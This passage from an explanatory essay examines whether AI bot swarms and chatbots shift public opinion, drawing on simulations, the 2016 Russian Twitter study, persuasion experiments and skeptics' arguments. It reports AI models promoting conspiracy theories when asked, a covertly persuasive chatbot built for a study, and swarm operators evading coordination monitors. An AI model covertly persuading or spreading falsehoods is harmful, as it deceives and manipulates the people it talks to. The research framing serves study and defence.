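Because the links between accounts are hidden, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor live traffic for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits, and to offer users an optional "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from swarms. Monitoring coordination avoids the need for a central body to decide what is true. But they expect operators to adapt, for instance by imitating the statistical pattern of a real grassroots campaign. They also acknowledge that swarms could use the shields against genuine users by filing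 false reports.

### Simulated people and simulated bots

Researchers cannot ethically flood a real town with bots, so many have used agent-based models, which are computer programs in which simulated people follow simple rules and influence one another. The rules are the researchers' assumptions, and running the model shows what follows from them.

Some of these models rest on the spiral of silence, a theory that people who believe their view is unpopular tend to keep it to themselves, which makes it look even less popular. Suppose a resident who opposes the fare rise posts about it only if at least half of the posts in the feed agree. With five posts against the rise and four in favor, the resident posts. Two bots then each add a post in favor, making it five to six, and the resident stops posting. The resident's friends now see one fewer post against the rise, so some of them stop posting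 too, including people who never saw a bot.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process in a network. When opinion was highly polarized, bots that made up 2 to 4 percent of the participants could tip the balance in two out of three cases, depending on their position in the network and how densely connected it was. If the two camps start about equal, as "highly polarized" suggests, one would expect either to win about half the time without any bots, so the bots would have raised their side's chances only from about a half to two-thirds.

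The model also always ended in consensus, whereas real disputes often continue for years with both sides posting loudly. The most central participant in the model determined the result 60 to 70 percent of the time. Cabrera et al., in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, found that a minority opinion survived more easily in a network split into many small communities, and that a network-wide spiral of silence was more likely when the communities had more connections between them.

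Bots may spread opinions further when they are less active. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, modeled people who each hold several beliefs and send messages to their neighbors in a ring-shaped network. The chance that a neighbor adopts a belief equals the share of beliefs the two already have in common. If a user and a friend start with the same five beliefs and a bot changes one of the user's, the friend adopts the new belief with a probability of 80 percent. If the bot changes four, the probability falls to 20 percent. An active, well-connected bot therefore isolates the people it converts, while a less active one leaves them able to influence others. Keijzer and Mäs conclude that bots with little direct contact with people may still matter, and that the number of messages bots send may be a poor measure of their influence.

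*Information Pollution by Social Bots* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulated users who had limited attention and preferred good information. In the simulation, bots did more harm by reaching a critical fraction of the network than by posting attention-grabbing content.

Newer simulations replace the fixed rules with language models. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) used a language model to write the simulated users' posts. Each user had an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of activity and a degree of stubbornness. At every step one user posted, and connected users updated their opinions. Polarization rose noticeably when the researchers turned a few users into manipulators, who had extreme opinions, posted more often and were harder to sway. Having other users argue back, or changing who saw what, reduced polarization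 but generally did not return it to its original level.

Two features of this design favor the manipulators. They were existing users, in some versions the best connected, and they kept their audiences. A new bot starts with no followers, although an operator who hijacks a popular account would have the same advantage. The measure of polarization also seems to count the manipulators themselves. It is the variance of opinions over all users, which is the average squared distance from the mean opinion:

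$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}(o_v - \bar{o})^2$$

Suppose 1,000 users have a mean opinion of 0 and a variance of 0.25. If 20 typical users become manipulators, half with an opinion of −1 and half with an opinion of 1, the variance rises to (980 × 0.25 + 20 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.265. This is a 6 percent increase, even if no other user's opinion changes.

Much depends on how strongly people respond to what they see. The bias formula can show this if people's real support moves each week by a fraction $a$ of the gap between it and the support they see:

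$$p_{\text{next}} = p + a \, b(q - p)$$

In the town with 40 percent support and 22.5 percent bot posts, all in favor, suppose residents close 2 percent of the gap between their actual support and the support they see in posts each week. Actual support then reaches 52.5 percent after a year, and the false majority becomes a true one. If they close 0.2 percent of the gap each week, support reaches only 41.4 percent. Given unlimited time, support approaches 100 percent in both cases, because the bots keep posting in favor and residents always move a little toward what they see. The formula leaves out other influences on real residents, such as friends, newspapers and everyday experience.

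### What Twitter users saw in 2016

The best evidence on whether covert accounts change opinions through a feed concerns the Russian Internet Research Agency. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 presidential campaign. They linked the answers to the posts in each person's timeline to identify which posts from Russian accounts each person might have seen.

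In the last month of the campaign, an average user had about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Russian accounts thus wrote less than 3 percent of the posts from these three sources. Even if all of their posts had supported a side that had 40 percent support in the other posts, they would have raised its apparent support by less than 2 percentage points.

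Exposure was very uneven. One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of it. By a rough calculation from the published totals, each was exposed to well over 100 Russian posts a day for seven months. The median user in the final month was exposed to none. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who probably supported Trump already.

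Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in people's positions on issues, their polarization or their votes. Most of the posts reached users because ordinary accounts they followed had retweeted them. The study counted these retweets, so it partly addresses Keijzer and Mäs's concern that weakly connected accounts can spread opinions through other people. It could not count Russian claims that people repeated in their own words.

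The study has two other limitations. Its sample is too small to detect a shift of a fraction of a percentage point, which can decide a close election. It also compared people who saw many Russian posts with people who saw few, so it would miss any effect shared by both groups. For example, many newspapers quoted Russian accounts as ordinary Americans, and their readers saw those quotations even if they had no Russian posts in their timelines.

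Schroeder and colleagues attribute the campaign's small effect partly to its reliance on human staff, who are expensive and slow to test new messages. AI removes much of that expense and delay. But the agency's posts were rare in most timelines because few people followed or retweeted its accounts, and cheaper writing does not by itself attract followers or retweets.

### Conversations with AI systems

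Conversations between one person and an AI system give a very different impression of its power to persuade. A person in a conversation pays attention for several minutes and gets an answer to each objection, but may glance at a post in a feed and scroll on.

AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters who included four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In another test, participants could give any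 part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from how much information AI delivers. Its average reply had 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Social media posts are usually short, so a bot loses most of this advantage in any one exchange, but it can still reply to thousands of people at once.

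The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on participants better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale and lowered it by 12.1 points. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The standard version, with its safeguards, raised and lowered belief by about as much.

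The effect was fairly easy to reverse. After the model corrected its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers told participants that the model had misled them. People who read a false story in a feed rarely get such a correction. Instructing the model to use only accurate information cut its effect on belief by about two-thirds. Of four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and the other three complied.

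Participants in one of the experiments also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Those who had heard the case for the theory became only slightly more willing to share a post supporting it, while those who had heard the case against it became much less willing. This matters for amplification because people don't spread a false belief through their posts if they keep it to themselves. However, participants faced no real consequences for sharing these mock posts.

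None of these experiments shows what happens when people haven't asked for the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they randomly assigned some users to a version that covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

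| What people encountered | Immediate change toward the AI's side | Change after 5 to 10 months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation about a British policy | 12.9 points on a 0–100 scale | 1.9 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| One conversation arguing for a conspiracy theory | 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale | – | Costello and colleagues |
| One open conversation about basic income | 21 points in the share of people on the AI's side | – | Velez and colleagues |
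| Eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income | 1 point in the share of people on the AI's side | – | Velez and colleagues |

The covert chatbot had an estimated effect of 1 point, but its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive three-question measure, the chatbot had a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

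The covert chatbot failed partly because it seldom had an opportunity to present arguments. The researchers chose a subject related to jobs and money and added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, but 40 percent of users still never encountered an argument about basic income.

How rarely people heard the argument explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised the share who heard it by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for those who heard it, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Users whose everyday conversations gave more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as others, but it did not change their opinions any more. Passing remarks seem to persuade people only weakly, however often they hear them, at least within eight weeks.

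This experiment probably comes closest to testing a bot that brings up bus fares under a post about a burst water main. But a chatbot is only one speaker in a private conversation. Velez and colleagues did not test a swarm, in which the same remark would seem to come from many neighbors.

The effect on a whole population is roughly the effect on each person multiplied by the share of people reached. If bots drew 5 percent of a town into conversations as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, average opinion would move by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points. Some months later the shift would be about 0.1 points. Even 5 percent is a lot of residents to engage in 14-minute conversations about a topic like bus fares.

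### The skeptics' case

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that elections are hard to influence, whatever tools a campaign uses. They reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI mattered much less than many had predicted.

Much of their evidence comes from attempts at persuasion that had far more money and reach than any known bot network. One campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and had only a minimal effect. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Researchers also removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

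Simon and Altay explain these results by how people approach politics. Most voters already have a party, a social group and firm opinions before a message reaches them, and they tend to trust their own beliefs over what others tell them. People also have limited attention, so a campaign that can write a million messages still has to get people to read them, which has always been harder than writing them. This fits what Velez and colleagues found a year later, when a chatbot that people used every week still had trouble raising its subject.

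They also argue that politicians are a larger source of falsehood than AI. A national leader who lies has a huge audience, loyal supporters and reporters who will repeat the lie, while a new bot has none of these. The 2016 figures support their point about reach, since politicians' posts appeared in people's timelines about nine times as often as Russian ones.

Comparing politicians with bots can mislead, however, because the two often work together. Politicians and parties can run bots themselves, and bots can repeat a politician's false claim until it looks like a popular belief. Schroeder and colleagues agree that domestic political elites are among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and add that these elites may refuse to restrict a tool that helps them.

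The skeptics' main argument is about audiences, so better AI models do not overturn it. But the skeptics' evidence is mostly about votes and opinions of candidates in well-known contests, where people's views are firmest. Bots could matter more in a county planning dispute, where few people may have firm opinions and there may be very little other news coverage.

### Attention, trust and perceived majorities

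A campaign can affect what people argue about or whom they trust without changing any votes. Simon and Altay themselves write that researchers now favor models of small, indirect media effects, such as agenda setting, over models of strong, direct ones. The finding that political ads barely change votes is therefore weak evidence about whether bots can make a topic prominent.

Attention has the best evidence of the three. The Storm-1516 stories about Zelenskyy's supposed luxuries became a noticeable part of the conversation about him on X, whether or not anyone believed them. Bots may also change the character of a debate. Bulat and Hilbert (2024), in *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication*, scored the emotions in about 395,000 tweets from the first Democratic presidential debate of 2019 and measured how predictable the sequence of scores was. Greater bot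 activity went with more complex and less predictable sequences. But bots may have been most active at the debate's most eventful moments, when people's reactions were also hardest to predict.

Beliefs about what the majority thinks can affect decisions even when residents' own views stay the same. For example, a councillor who believes that 53.5 percent of the town supports the fare rise may vote for it. Outside simulations, no study covered here has measured how much bots change people's estimates of majority opinion. Researchers could measure this without deceiving a whole town by showing participants the same feed with and without coordinated accounts, then asking them what share of the town supports the rise.

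Costello and colleagues offer a hint that public statements can change separately from private beliefs, as the spiral of silence requires. Even among participants whose belief in a conspiracy theory did not move in the direction the model argued, those who heard the case against the theory became less inclined to share posts supporting it, compared with those who heard the case for it. However, they were responding to an argument, not to an apparent majority.

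Bots may reduce trust even if most people recognize them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. Undetected bots could increase that skepticism by giving people a reason to doubt genuine posts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because it leaves people unsure which other accounts are real.

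Bots can leave even a careful reader unsure what most people think. Suppose the councillor knows that bots write 22.5 percent of the posts about bus fares, but not which posts they write or which side they favor. In the feed, 53.5 percent of posts support the fare rise. If every bot supports the rise, people's real support is (0.535 − 0.225) ÷ 0.775, or 40 percent. If every bot opposes it, real support is 0.535 ÷ 0.775, or 69 percent. The councillor therefore cannot tell whether a clear minority or a large majority of people support the rise. If moderators removed 80 percent of the bots, about 43 percent of posts would support the rise, and the same calculation would put real support between 40 and 46 percent.
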